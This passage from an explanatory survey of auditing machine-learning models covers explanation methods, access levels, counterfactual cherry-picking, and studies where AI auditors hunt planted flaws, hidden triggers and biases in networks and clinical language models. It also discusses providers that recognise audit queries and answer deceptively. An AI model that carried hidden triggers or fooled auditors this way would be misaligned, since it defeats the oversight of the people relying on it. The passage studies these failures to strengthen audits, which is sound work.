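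A surrogate can also rely on inputs that the original model never uses. Rudin criticises ProPublica on these grounds. ProPublica fitted a formula to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But if COMPAS uses age and criminal history in a way the formula could not capture, the formula may have given weight to race only because race correlates with what it missed. This criticism does not affect ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates, which needed no surrogate.

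### Looking for planted shortcuts

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanations on image models with planted shortcuts. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They altered one class of training images, such as the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, by adding a hospital tag or a striped pattern, or by blurring the background. To confirm that the models had learned the shortcut, they made the same change to images from other classes. The flawed models switched their prediction to the altered class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for sound models trained for comparison.

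The researchers tested three families of explanation. The first was feature attribution, using four kinds of saliency map. The second was concept activation, in which the user supplies examples of a concept, such as images with tags, and the method measures how strongly the concept affects predictions. The third ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the saliency maps of flawed models highlighted it. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On hand X-rays, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for flawed models, but they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for sound models, which ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for the flawed model and 0.76 for the sound one, so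 a highlighted tag was no evidence that the model relied on it. An auditor who suspected the tag would do better to add it to other images and see whether the predictions changed, which is how the researchers had confirmed the flaw. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the saliency maps, even for someone looking for it.

Auditors usually don't know what shortcut a model has learned, and may have no images that contain it. On ordinary hand X-rays, three of the four saliency methods produced maps for flawed models that only weakly resembled the maps for sound ones. The flaw had evidently changed the maps, but an auditor with a single model has no sound copy to compare it with. Concept activation revealed the flaw only if the user tested the right concept.

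Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them got a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
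|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had no warning less enthusiastic about the flawed models, but these people still didn't reject them. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the models.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the problem lies partly with the human reader. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on simple computer-generated images. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested whether it could tell which of the remaining 60 were flawed. On one set of images its accuracy ranged from 71% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Explanations that showed influential training images worked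 best. When the planted signal was a small square, the classifier was at least 86% accurate with these explanations, even on images without the square.

Explanations therefore contain information about unknown shortcuts, though people often cannot see it. But the classifier needed 70 models with the same flaw for training. Someone auditing one hospital's model has no such collection and would have to guess the flaw before building one.

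### Why an attribution can fit opposite behaviours

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that part of the difficulty is mathematical. Their theorem covers methods that give each input a share of the prediction and have two properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share depends only on that input's effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients add up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

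When a model has only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose a model predicts a 22% risk for a patient with a blood pressure of 120, and the average prediction is 20%. The attribution is +2 points whether the predicted risk rises from 20% at a pressure of 110 to 24% at 130, or falls from 24% to 20%. A positive attribution therefore does not mean that raising the input raises the predicted risk, or a zero attribution that the input has no effect.

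The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Suppose an auditor wants to tell two possible behaviours of a model apart near a particular patient, using only the attribution. For any rule the auditor adopts, the guaranteed chance of detecting one behaviour is no higher than the worst-case chance of reporting it when the other is present, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin. The proof requires a family of models flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't.

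A worst-case theorem leaves open whether attributions work on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the prediction, and whether the prediction was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

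Querying the model directly works better. To find out whether a prediction depends on an input, an auditor can try random values of that input near the original one and see whether the prediction changes. Let ε be the change the auditor wants to detect, δ the range to search and L the steepest slope the model can have. After n queries, the chance of missing a change is at most (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, this bound is 0.6ⁿ, so five queries would detect the change at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several inputs may matter in combination. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

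Correlated inputs cause another problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs by importance can be faithful to each model, stay the same when the developer retrains the model, and avoid ties. Suppose a lender's data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which largely overlap. Training may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and retraining with different random numbers may produce an equally good one that relies mostly on the ratio. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same must either declare a tie or be wrong about one of them.

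In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68%. They recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, which brings reversals below 1%. But the average describes a group of models, and an auditor may have to judge the one the lender uses. A ranking can still be faithful to a single model, but the auditor can't count on it holding after the next update. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race or its proxies can measure their combined influence, as Adler and colleagues did, instead of ranking them.

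### When one counterfactual is enough

Counterfactual explanations have a stronger theoretical case. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who submits cases to a model's owner and receives only yes-or-no decisions and explanations. The auditor wants to know whether changing a particular input can ever change the decision. If the model is linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off, a single counterfactual answers the question.

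Suppose a lender approves a loan when 3 × income + 4 × savings is at least 50, in units that make the two comparable. The auditor does not know this formula and wants to find out whether the model also uses age. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 4 scores 25, so the lender rejects the application. The nearest approved applicant has an income of 6 and savings of 8, which gives 50. Income and savings rise by 3 and 4, the same as their weights, because the shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle and so changes each input in proportion to its weight. If age had any weight, the two applicants would also differ in age. They don't, so the model ignores age for every applicant.

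Without explanations, the auditor could submit pairs of applicants who differ only in age and check whether the decisions differ. If age affected the decision in one pair in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding such a pair. Explanations lose their advantage if the auditor can see the weighted sum, because changing one applicant's age would then show whether age has any weight.

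Other explanations save fewer queries. An anchor describes a region around a case where every input gets the same decision, and at worst the auditor learns nothing from it beyond the decision. For a decision tree, the explanation can be the series of questions that led to the decision. Yadav and colleagues tested audits that use this kind of explanation on credit data, with trees of 234 to 1,030 nodes. Their auditor needed an average of 17 to 54 queries to find out that a tree used the applicant's sex, compared with 176 to 905 for random testing.

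These results depend on the auditor knowing the model's type. If the boundary is curved, one counterfactual reveals its direction at only one point, and age could matter elsewhere. The model's owner must also return the true nearest case. The auditor can test this by sampling applicants closer than the one the owner named, since finding an approved applicant among them would prove the owner's answer wrong. But if the owner answers every query from a different model, no number of queries will reveal the substitution.

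### Choosing which counterfactual to show

An owner can also mislead an auditor with counterfactuals that are all true. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender has claimed to prefer explanations that change the fewest inputs, but gives her the one that changes two instead of the one that changes only her sex. By their definition this is cherry-picking, because a better explanation was available under the lender's own rule.

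The researchers tried to detect this in a model trained on US census data. They generated ten counterfactuals per person and had an imaginary provider avoid any that changed sex, marital status or relationship. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the original record, an auditor with the code could recalculate the distances and expose the deception. When it claimed instead to choose the one with the fewest changes, many counterfactuals tied, and checking the first ten people revealed no deception. Among the first 100, eight had received an explanation that broke the stated rule. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten people at random would miss the deception about 43% of the time.

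Manipulation is even harder to detect for auditors who don't have the full procedure. The software picks counterfactuals partly at random, so Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs with matching random settings. In 25 pairs, the counterfactuals that avoided the sensitive inputs changed fewer inputs on average than the unrestricted ones, so the manipulated explanations looked better by that measure. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect manipulation afterwards.

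Cherry-picking also undermines the single-query audit of a linear model, because an owner can hide the model's use of age by avoiding counterfactuals that change age. An auditor with query access should therefore generate the counterfactuals independently, or change the sensitive input and compare the decisions.

### A simple explanation for a regulator

A regulator who can't examine a lender's whole model might require a simple description of it. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models this as a game. The lender wants the most accurate predictions, while the regulator also cares about something else, such as equal approval rates. The regulator sees only a linear formula that approximates the lender's model using a few variables, and sets conditions on that formula. The lender can then choose any aspect of its model that the formula doesn't capture.

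Whether the description helps depends on which variables it covers. Suppose the lender's model uses past defaults and whether an applicant has a home-equity credit line. People with these credit lines are more likely than others to repay in a good economy but less likely to in a recession. The regulator worries about recessions and would want the model to count the credit line against applicants, whereas the lender counts it in their favour. A description of how the model treats past defaults may account for most of its predictions and look satisfactory, because the regulator and the lender agree about past defaults, but it would take a description of how the model treats the credit line to expose their disagreement.

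Blattner and colleagues therefore distinguish a general explanation, which captures as much of the model's behaviour as possible, from a targeted one, which covers the variables most closely related to the conflict. If the concern is unequal approval rates, a targeted explanation covers the variables that best predict group membership, even if others predict default better.

The alternative is to allow only models simple enough for the regulator to see in full. The two sides may want different predictions for the same applicants. The researchers proved that, in this case, a complex model with a targeted explanation serves the regulator better if a few variables can describe the disagreement more accurately than they can describe the regulator's ideal model. A simple model is better when the disagreement is large and complicated.

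One study used about 300,000 US credit files to simulate a lender that relied on gradient-boosted trees and more than 500 variables. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Regulation based on a general explanation of the model reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and regulation based on a targeted explanation reduced it almost to zero, while the predictions remained good. Requiring a linear model with a few variables reduced the gap by only 1 point and made the predictions considerably less accurate.

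This result assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does and can enforce conditions on the description. A regulator who can run the model on test applications and knows each applicant's group can measure the approval gap directly. Targeted explanations seem more useful for problems that do not show up in current outcomes, such as losses in a future recession, but the regulator must then know which variables will matter.

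### Replacing the opaque model

Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models, which people can follow, instead of explaining opaque ones. If a surrogate model used to explain an opaque one always agreed with it, the opaque model would be unnecessary. If the surrogate agrees 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a judge or doctor cannot tell which. People can also see what an interpretable model leaves out. COMPAS, which is opaque, does not consider how serious the current offence is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it.

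Some of the evidence on accuracy comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of rules with the lowest sum of its error rate and a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data, CORELS found a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger improvements came from correcting data problems that interpretable models had helped to reveal.

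COMPAS is easy to match, as Dressel and Farid's two-input formula showed, so matching it does not mean that every complex model is unnecessary. The simulated lender is stronger evidence against that claim, because its simple and complex models were built from the same credit files and the simple one predicted considerably worse. But a linear formula with a few variables is only one kind of interpretable model, and a more carefully built interpretable model might have narrowed the gap.

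Other comparisons on tabular data, where each input has its own meaning, also give mixed results. In Liu and Yang's stroke data, logistic regression ranked patients as well as the more complex models did. eCARTv5 and Epic's revised sepsis model outperformed their simpler predecessors, but in each case the developers changed more than the type of model, so the gains may not all come from complexity.

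The case for replacing opaque models with interpretable ones is weaker for images. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would be of little use. Rudin accepts that deep learning has made image models much more accurate, but she argues that developers can still build some interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. She suggests models that base their predictions on similar past cases. A radiologist could see which earlier X-ray such a model had matched to a new one. If a neural network judges the similarity, however, the radiologist still cannot follow the whole computation, and the match may be based on a hospital tag.

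Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. For eCARTv5, developers could fit an interpretable model to the same inputs, which would show how much of any improvement comes from the model's complexity and how much from additional data.

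## How much access an auditor needs

A developer who keeps an opaque model has to decide how much of it an auditor may see. More access allows more kinds of tests, but it can expose trade secrets and personal data and makes the audit slower and more expensive.

### Levels of access

An auditor with the least access sees only past decisions, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Query access lets the auditor choose the inputs, and internal access adds the model's weights or code. Access to training data and documentation is separate, because an auditor can have it without being able to run the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access, which can include design decisions, details of how customers use the model and the results of the developer's own tests.

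| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Compare scores with outcomes, and errors between groups | Test cases that have not come up |
| Queries | Run behavioural tests on any input | See how the model computes its answers |
| Weights | Trace the computation and retrain a copy | Learn why the developers made their choices |
| Training data and documentation | Check the target, labels and inputs | Establish how the finished model behaves |

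Documentation can reveal in minutes a fault that takes outsiders months to find. An auditor who read that Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, or that a health system's algorithm predicted cost, would have known what to test. Cen and Alur use the example of Facebook, which began around 2017 to weight emotional "reactions" five times as heavily as "likes" when ranking posts. Posts that attracted angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation, but the company did not notice the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the formula could have questioned it earlier. Auditors still need to test the finished model, because the same data and training procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness.

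Some arrangements let auditors use a model's weights without taking a copy. The auditor can run analyses on the developer's servers, or write tests using a mock model, and the developer then runs those tests on the real one. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures, together with confidentiality contracts like those used in financial auditing, can reduce the risk of leaks to a level that companies already accept. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to design a remote interface that is flexible and secure, since some harmless-looking outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

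### Finding out whether, or finding out why

Casper and colleagues conclude that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five of their objections to query-only audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. In her view, auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and leave others to find out why.

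One objection is that a system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and will miss unusual failures. O'Neil replies that she does not guess, but uses all the historical data she can get on how the system treated real people. This is a good answer for common harms in a system with a long record. But auditors can learn little from historical data about people unlike those the model has already scored, and a model not yet in use has no such data.

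Casper and colleagues also object that query access does not let auditors test the parts of a system separately and gives them little help in repairing it. O'Neil agrees but doesn't consider this a flaw. If an algorithm treats Black patients badly, an audit succeeds by showing that it does. She adds that auditors who also sold repairs would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only the ones they could fix.

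The two sides disagree most about models that pass a test for the wrong reasons. A model may satisfy a statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model to pass it. O'Neil says that auditors should not care about the reasoning as long as the model consistently passes a battery of tests. The pneumonia model that could recognise hospitals supports O'Neil, because outcome data exposed it without anyone looking inside. But this worked only because the researchers also had images from Indiana, so a lot depends on what counts as passing consistently. In reply to a reader, O'Neil says that even systems people think they understand need constant monitoring.

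O'Neil and Casper et al. both consider explanations based on queries unreliable. O'Neil would stop asking for explanations, whereas Casper et al. expect better ones from methods that use the model's weights. For feature attribution, at least, the evidence is discouraging, because integrated gradients, which use a model's internals, did little better than guessing in tests by Bilodeau et al.

A stronger argument for internal access is that it might provide evidence that a failure will not happen. A finite number of queries can never guarantee this without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues give the example of auditing whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views. If no classifier can tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to be treating the two groups differently. An auditor could similarly test whether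 a medical model's internal activity reveals a patient's race. A negative result would be reassuring only if the search was thorough, because a weak classifier may miss information that the model uses.

The two sides also have different systems in mind. Casper and colleagues write mainly about large generative models, where an auditor may want to rule out a dangerous ability before release. O'Neil's audits rely on records of how deployed systems treated people. Most risk scores in hospitals, lending and courts resemble the systems she describes, so auditors can answer most questions about them using outcome data and queries.

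### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur take a middle position. They regard query access as the minimum because its results concern the actual model, and because the same test still works after the developer switches to a different kind of model. Whether the auditor needs more depends on what they have to prove. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the evidence would be very unlikely if it were true. The burden of proof falls on the auditor if the model is presumed to comply with the rules, and on the provider if it is presumed not to.

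Suppose a rule allows a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women to differ by at most 5 percentage points. An auditor examines 200 men and 200 women, the tool selects about half of each group, and the observed gap is 8 points. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 16 points. That range includes gaps within the limit and gaps above it, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance. With 20,000 men and 20,000 women, the same observed gap would give a plausible range of about 7 to 9 points, and the tool would fail under either presumption.

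Presuming compliance therefore rewards a provider with something to hide for supplying little data. Under the opposite presumption, the provider has a reason to supply data, because even a tool that selected men and women at exactly the same rate would need records of about 540 people of each sex to pass. The earlier calculation that 3,000 cases without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 also puts the burden of proof on the provider, because the auditor presumes that the model fails more often than that until the data show otherwise.

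Cen and Alur find this ambiguity in New York City's rules for hiring tools, which require enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but do not specify the null hypothesis. A test can only reject a null hypothesis, not confirm it, so if the tool is presumed compliant and does comply, it makes no sense to collect more data until the result becomes significant. The rules also forbid auditors from inferring an applicant's race or sex when it is missing, so even an employer with many applicants may have too few usable records. Because the law concerns selection rates and not how the tool arrives at them, Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than query access and a realistic set of applicants.

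Statistics cannot determine which presumption is right. A regulator might reasonably presume compliance for a tool that sorts job adverts and non-compliance for one that decides who gets intensive care. The framework applies to groups of cases, so an individual can't use it to find out whether the model got their case wrong. Testing the finished model also can't settle a legal claim that depends on what the developers intended.

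### Comparing queries with weights

Two experiments from November 2026 tested whether seeing a model's weights helps an AI auditor find planted patterns and flaws. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained neural networks to predict death within a month in simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Ten of the 20 inputs were invented laboratory values, so medical knowledge could not help. In some networks, the risk rose once one of these values passed 6. In others, it rose only when two values were both high, and some had no planted relationship.

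GPT-6 Astra had to write a simpler formula that imitated each network. A relationship counted as recovered if the formula gave it the right direction and at least half its true strength. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra had only the weights, printed in its instructions. In others, it had a calculator (a tool for running code on the network) that gave it either the weights or only the network's predictions. The table shows in how many runs it recovered the planted relationship. A dash means the researchers did not run that test.

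| Weights in the network | Weights, no calculator | Weights and calculator | Queries and calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With the calculator, GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs and never reported one in the 21 runs on networks that had none. Its estimates were as accurate when it queried the network as when it saw the weights, so it did not need access to the weights. Without the calculator, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights, where it recovered the two-value relationship in only one of three runs. In the failed runs, it wrote that it could not carry out the calculation it had planned and instead described how the network behaved around one typical patient.

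Liu and Yang also set a task closer to a real audit. They trained a network on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. This lowered the network's log-odds for the group by 1.6, so a patient whose predicted risk should have been 50% would get 17%. With the calculator, GPT-6 Astra found the group in all six runs, three with weights and three with queries. On a similar network trained on complete records, it raised a false alarm in one of six runs, a run with weights.

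GPT-6 Astra found the group because the patients' predicted risk was lower than their other characteristics implied. A group that really did survive more often would show the same pattern, so someone would still have to check the death records. A short program that only queried the audited model found nearly the same group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang had designed the program's search knowing what kind of group to look for, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to design its own.

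Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested how much an AI auditor can find out from a network's weights alone. Their networks, most of which had 433 parameters, were meant to follow four written rules in deciding whether a request for a radiotherapy plan could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. In 12 of the 18 flawed networks, the training data had hidden one of the rules. For instance, every training request that broke the rule on radiation dose to the jaw also broke another rule, so the network could ignore the jaw rule and still pass any test drawn from similar requests. Three more networks applied a dose threshold that was off by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. The last three had a hidden trigger, which sent requests with a missing body structure to automated planning if the treatment target's volume fell within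 a narrow range.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the rules and the weights but no calculator. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks, missing two of the three triggers. It did worse on five healthy networks. It cleared two without being forced to answer, and a third only tentatively when forced. It raised a false alarm on the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. A hospital could not rely on such an auditor to approve a model.

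With at most 150 test requests and no access to the weights, Claude Opus 5.5 took two to three minutes to find a flaw, compared with up to tens of minutes when it read the weights. It found all five of the hidden-rule and threshold flaws it was tested on, judged the one healthy network correctly and found one of the three triggers. Nusrat and Nusrat also ran about 400,000 requests through every network and compared the answers with the written rules. This comparison separated every flawed network from every healthy one in less than a second. The method works only when people can write the correct answer as a formula, which they can't do for the risk of death.

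Hidden triggers are hard to find, whether an auditor queries the model or inspects its weights. If an auditor drew requests at random from the full range of inputs, as the researchers did for most of their tests, only about one in 400 would have both a missing structure and a volume in the trigger's range. Inspecting the weights does not solve the problem, because triggers can be built that no efficient inspection can reveal.

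Repairs did require internal access, because they involved editing the weights. Claude Opus 5.5 removed all 16 flaws it had found, usually by changing only a few weights. Some of the new weights were so large that the repaired networks failed in the lower-precision arithmetic that hospitals might use for speed. Most of the networks that failed sent every request to automated planning. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra's repairs were only partly successful, and a simple program did slightly better.

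These results do not show that queries are enough for large models. The simulated networks had 20 inputs, so a program could test all 190 pairs, but an X-ray has far too many pixels to test every pair. The planted flaws were also simple enough that, in the radiotherapy networks, a basic statistic calculated from the weights revealed every hidden rule. An AI auditor that can read small networks may not be able to read a large one. Nusrat and Nusrat cite an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra compared the weights of two copies of a language model with 270 million parameters and could not tell which one its developers had trained to agree with users.

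### Features inside larger models

Auditors of larger models can use tools that summarise the model's internal activity instead of reading the weights. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested such tools on clinical language models with about 8 billion parameters, more than 200,000 times as many as Liu and Yang's largest network. They planted one of three biases in each model: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, treating young patients too aggressively, or giving Asian patients lower doses.

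An AI auditor was given ten answers from a biased model and could then question the model. In some audits, it also had one of three tools that worked on the model's internal activity. Steering altered the activity to push the model towards honesty, another tool translated the activity into words, and the third listed the active features. A judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. All three tools helped the auditor identify a race bias, but steering lowered the auditor's scores for an age bias by 0.21 points.

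The auditor's success without internal tools depended largely on how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. An ordinary risk score comes without any reasoning, so an auditor could not use this clue. Wang and colleagues also found that the visibility of a bias was related to the side effects of training. For example, among models with the race bias, the bias was more visible in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy. Results from planted biases may therefore not hold for biases that models pick up from real data.

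The third tool used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. A person or a language model then names each feature based on the cases that activate it most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to two image models, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. The features corresponded to body parts, scan types and slice directions. An AI judge then tried to pick the right description out of five for each model's 100 clearest features. It succeeded for 83 features of one model and 70 of the other.

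Ten features were enough to keep 87.8% of one model's AUC on tasks such as identifying organs. The AUC fell from about 0.91 to about 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, so the loss is larger than it looks as a percentage. The experiment also excluded scans of diseased patients, and no clinician checked the names of the features, so it does not show whether the method can find a fault in a diagnostic model.

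Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used internal activity to look for shortcuts in a model that detects collapsed lungs. In their training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and nobody else did. They tested the model on patients with and without the disease, and with and without a drain, and in the worst of these four groups it was right 33.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a model trained on balanced data. A sparse autoencoder split the activity of the underlying image model into 12,288 features, and a language model reviewed the 120 that best distinguished diseased from healthy patients. The language model identified features for drains, electrode leads, text markers and image borders without any labels showing which patients had drains.

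A model can contain a feature without using it in its predictions, so Fel and colleagues retrained the model not to rely on the suspicious features. In several versions, its accuracy in the worst-performing group matched or exceeded that of the model trained on balanced data. The figures are rough because each group had only 25 test patients. Another limitation is that the language model's instructions had mentioned medical equipment. The internal method is most useful for suggesting which features to test. An auditor who cannot retrain the model could test whether it relies on them by altering images, which requires only queries.

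### Making sure the audited model is the one in use

An audit describes only the model the auditor queried. Customers may be using a different one, even if nobody intends to deceive. For example, the Dutch probation software ran a different OxRec formula from the one outsiders could check. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, mention a study of Facebook's effect on political polarisation that drew criticism after it emerged that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. A provider that can recognise an auditor's queries might also deliberately answer them differently. Several safeguards make this harder to do or easier to detect.

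The auditor can include cases whose correct answers they already know from an independent source. Suppose the provider alters m of its n answers, and the auditor knows the true answers to k of the cases. Let q be the chance that the provider fails to recognise a known case. Each known case then has a probability of qm/n of exposing the provider, so all k of them miss the deception with a probability of (1 − qm/n)ᵏ. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the chance of detection as:

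1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

The table shows the result for 400 cases if the provider never recognises a known one (q = 1).

| Altered answers | 5 known cases | 20 known cases | 50 known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 40 | 41% | 88% | 99% |

If the provider recognised half of the 20 known cases, the chance of detecting 40 altered answers would fall from 88% to 64%. Known cases detect widespread changes well but are likely to miss a handful. Yet altering two answers can change the gap between two groups of 200 by one percentage point, which can decide a borderline audit.

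The best reference cases are decisions the live service has already made, such as those a lender has sent to real applicants. If the model answered differently in the audit, the difference would need an explanation. Records of what really happened, such as who repaid a loan, are weaker evidence, because an honest model also gets some cases wrong. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who limits how far the model's answers may depart from the auditor's records. They prove that a provider who knows the records and the limit can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, if such answers exist. Auditors therefore have to keep their reference cases private, and a public dataset offers no protection against deliberate deception.

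Another safeguard is to hide the audit set from the provider. In the protocol of Godinot and colleagues, the provider first commits to answers for a much larger set of cases. The auditor then retrieves a random selection of those answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the provider from learning which answers the auditor retrieved. To be confident of passing, a provider would have to alter enough answers throughout the larger set to allow for random variation in the auditor's sample.

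Suppose the auditor chooses 400 cases out of 2,000, with two groups of equal size, and the true gap is one percentage point above the limit. By the researchers' formula, a provider that altered 220 of the 2,000 answers, or 11%, would pass at least 95% of the time. Checking 20 known cases would expose these changes about 90% of the time, compared with 10% for two altered answers in an ordinary audit. However, the formula gives a sufficient number of changes, which may not be the smallest that could work. A provider willing to risk failing could alter fewer answers and would be harder to catch.

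Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas to models trained on credit and COMPAS data, among others. Hiding the audit set often roughly doubled the calculated chance of detection. But on a dataset whose smallest group made up 8% of cases, the chance remained very small even with 50 known cases, because changing a few answers greatly shifts a small group's rate.

A provider can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a calculation on a model is correct without revealing the model. Some of these proofs cover the data a model receives in use, so they do not depend on a special audit set. The proofs require the provider's cooperation and can take a lot of computing power. Secure hardware can also protect the integrity of an audit, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

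For a hospital or lender, a log of live decisions may be the most practical safeguard. It should record each person's inputs, the score, the time and the version of the model. The auditor can draw random entries from the log, submit the inputs again and check that the scores match. If all of 300 sampled entries match, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the logged scores came from something other than the audited model. The log also has to be complete, so the auditor should collect decision letters directly from applicants, or scores from patients' records, and check that each one appears in the log.

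## Measuring what happens when a model is used

Even after an auditor confirms that the model in use is the one they tested, they don't know whether it helps anyone. Staff may ignore its scores, or act on them in ways that work no better than what they did before.

### Scores that people ignore or trust too much

In a trial at a Dutch emergency department, doctors saw a machine-learning estimate of some patients' risk of dying within 31 days. ReachMD reports that the trial enrolled 1,303 patients, 644 of them in the group with scores. The doctors saw the score after examining the patient and making a preliminary plan, which they rarely changed. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups.

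Trusting a model too much can also do harm. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) describes an experiment in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with help from an image model. Less experienced dermatologists tended to accept advice that contradicted their own diagnosis, even when they had been very confident. Experienced ones usually changed their minds only when they were unsure. In the rare cases when they gave up a confident diagnosis, the model's advice tended to lead them to a wrong one.

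Judges often disregard risk scores. Kentucky has used some kind of algorithm to inform decisions about pretrial custody since the 1970s and made its use mandatory in 2011. Virginia adopted one statewide in 2002. Both states wanted to reduce their jail and prison populations, but many judges ignored the recommendations, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which presents research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically. A score can lend legitimacy to a decision that a judge makes under competing pressures. A score that judges cite only when it supports what they would have done anyway has no effect on who goes to jail.

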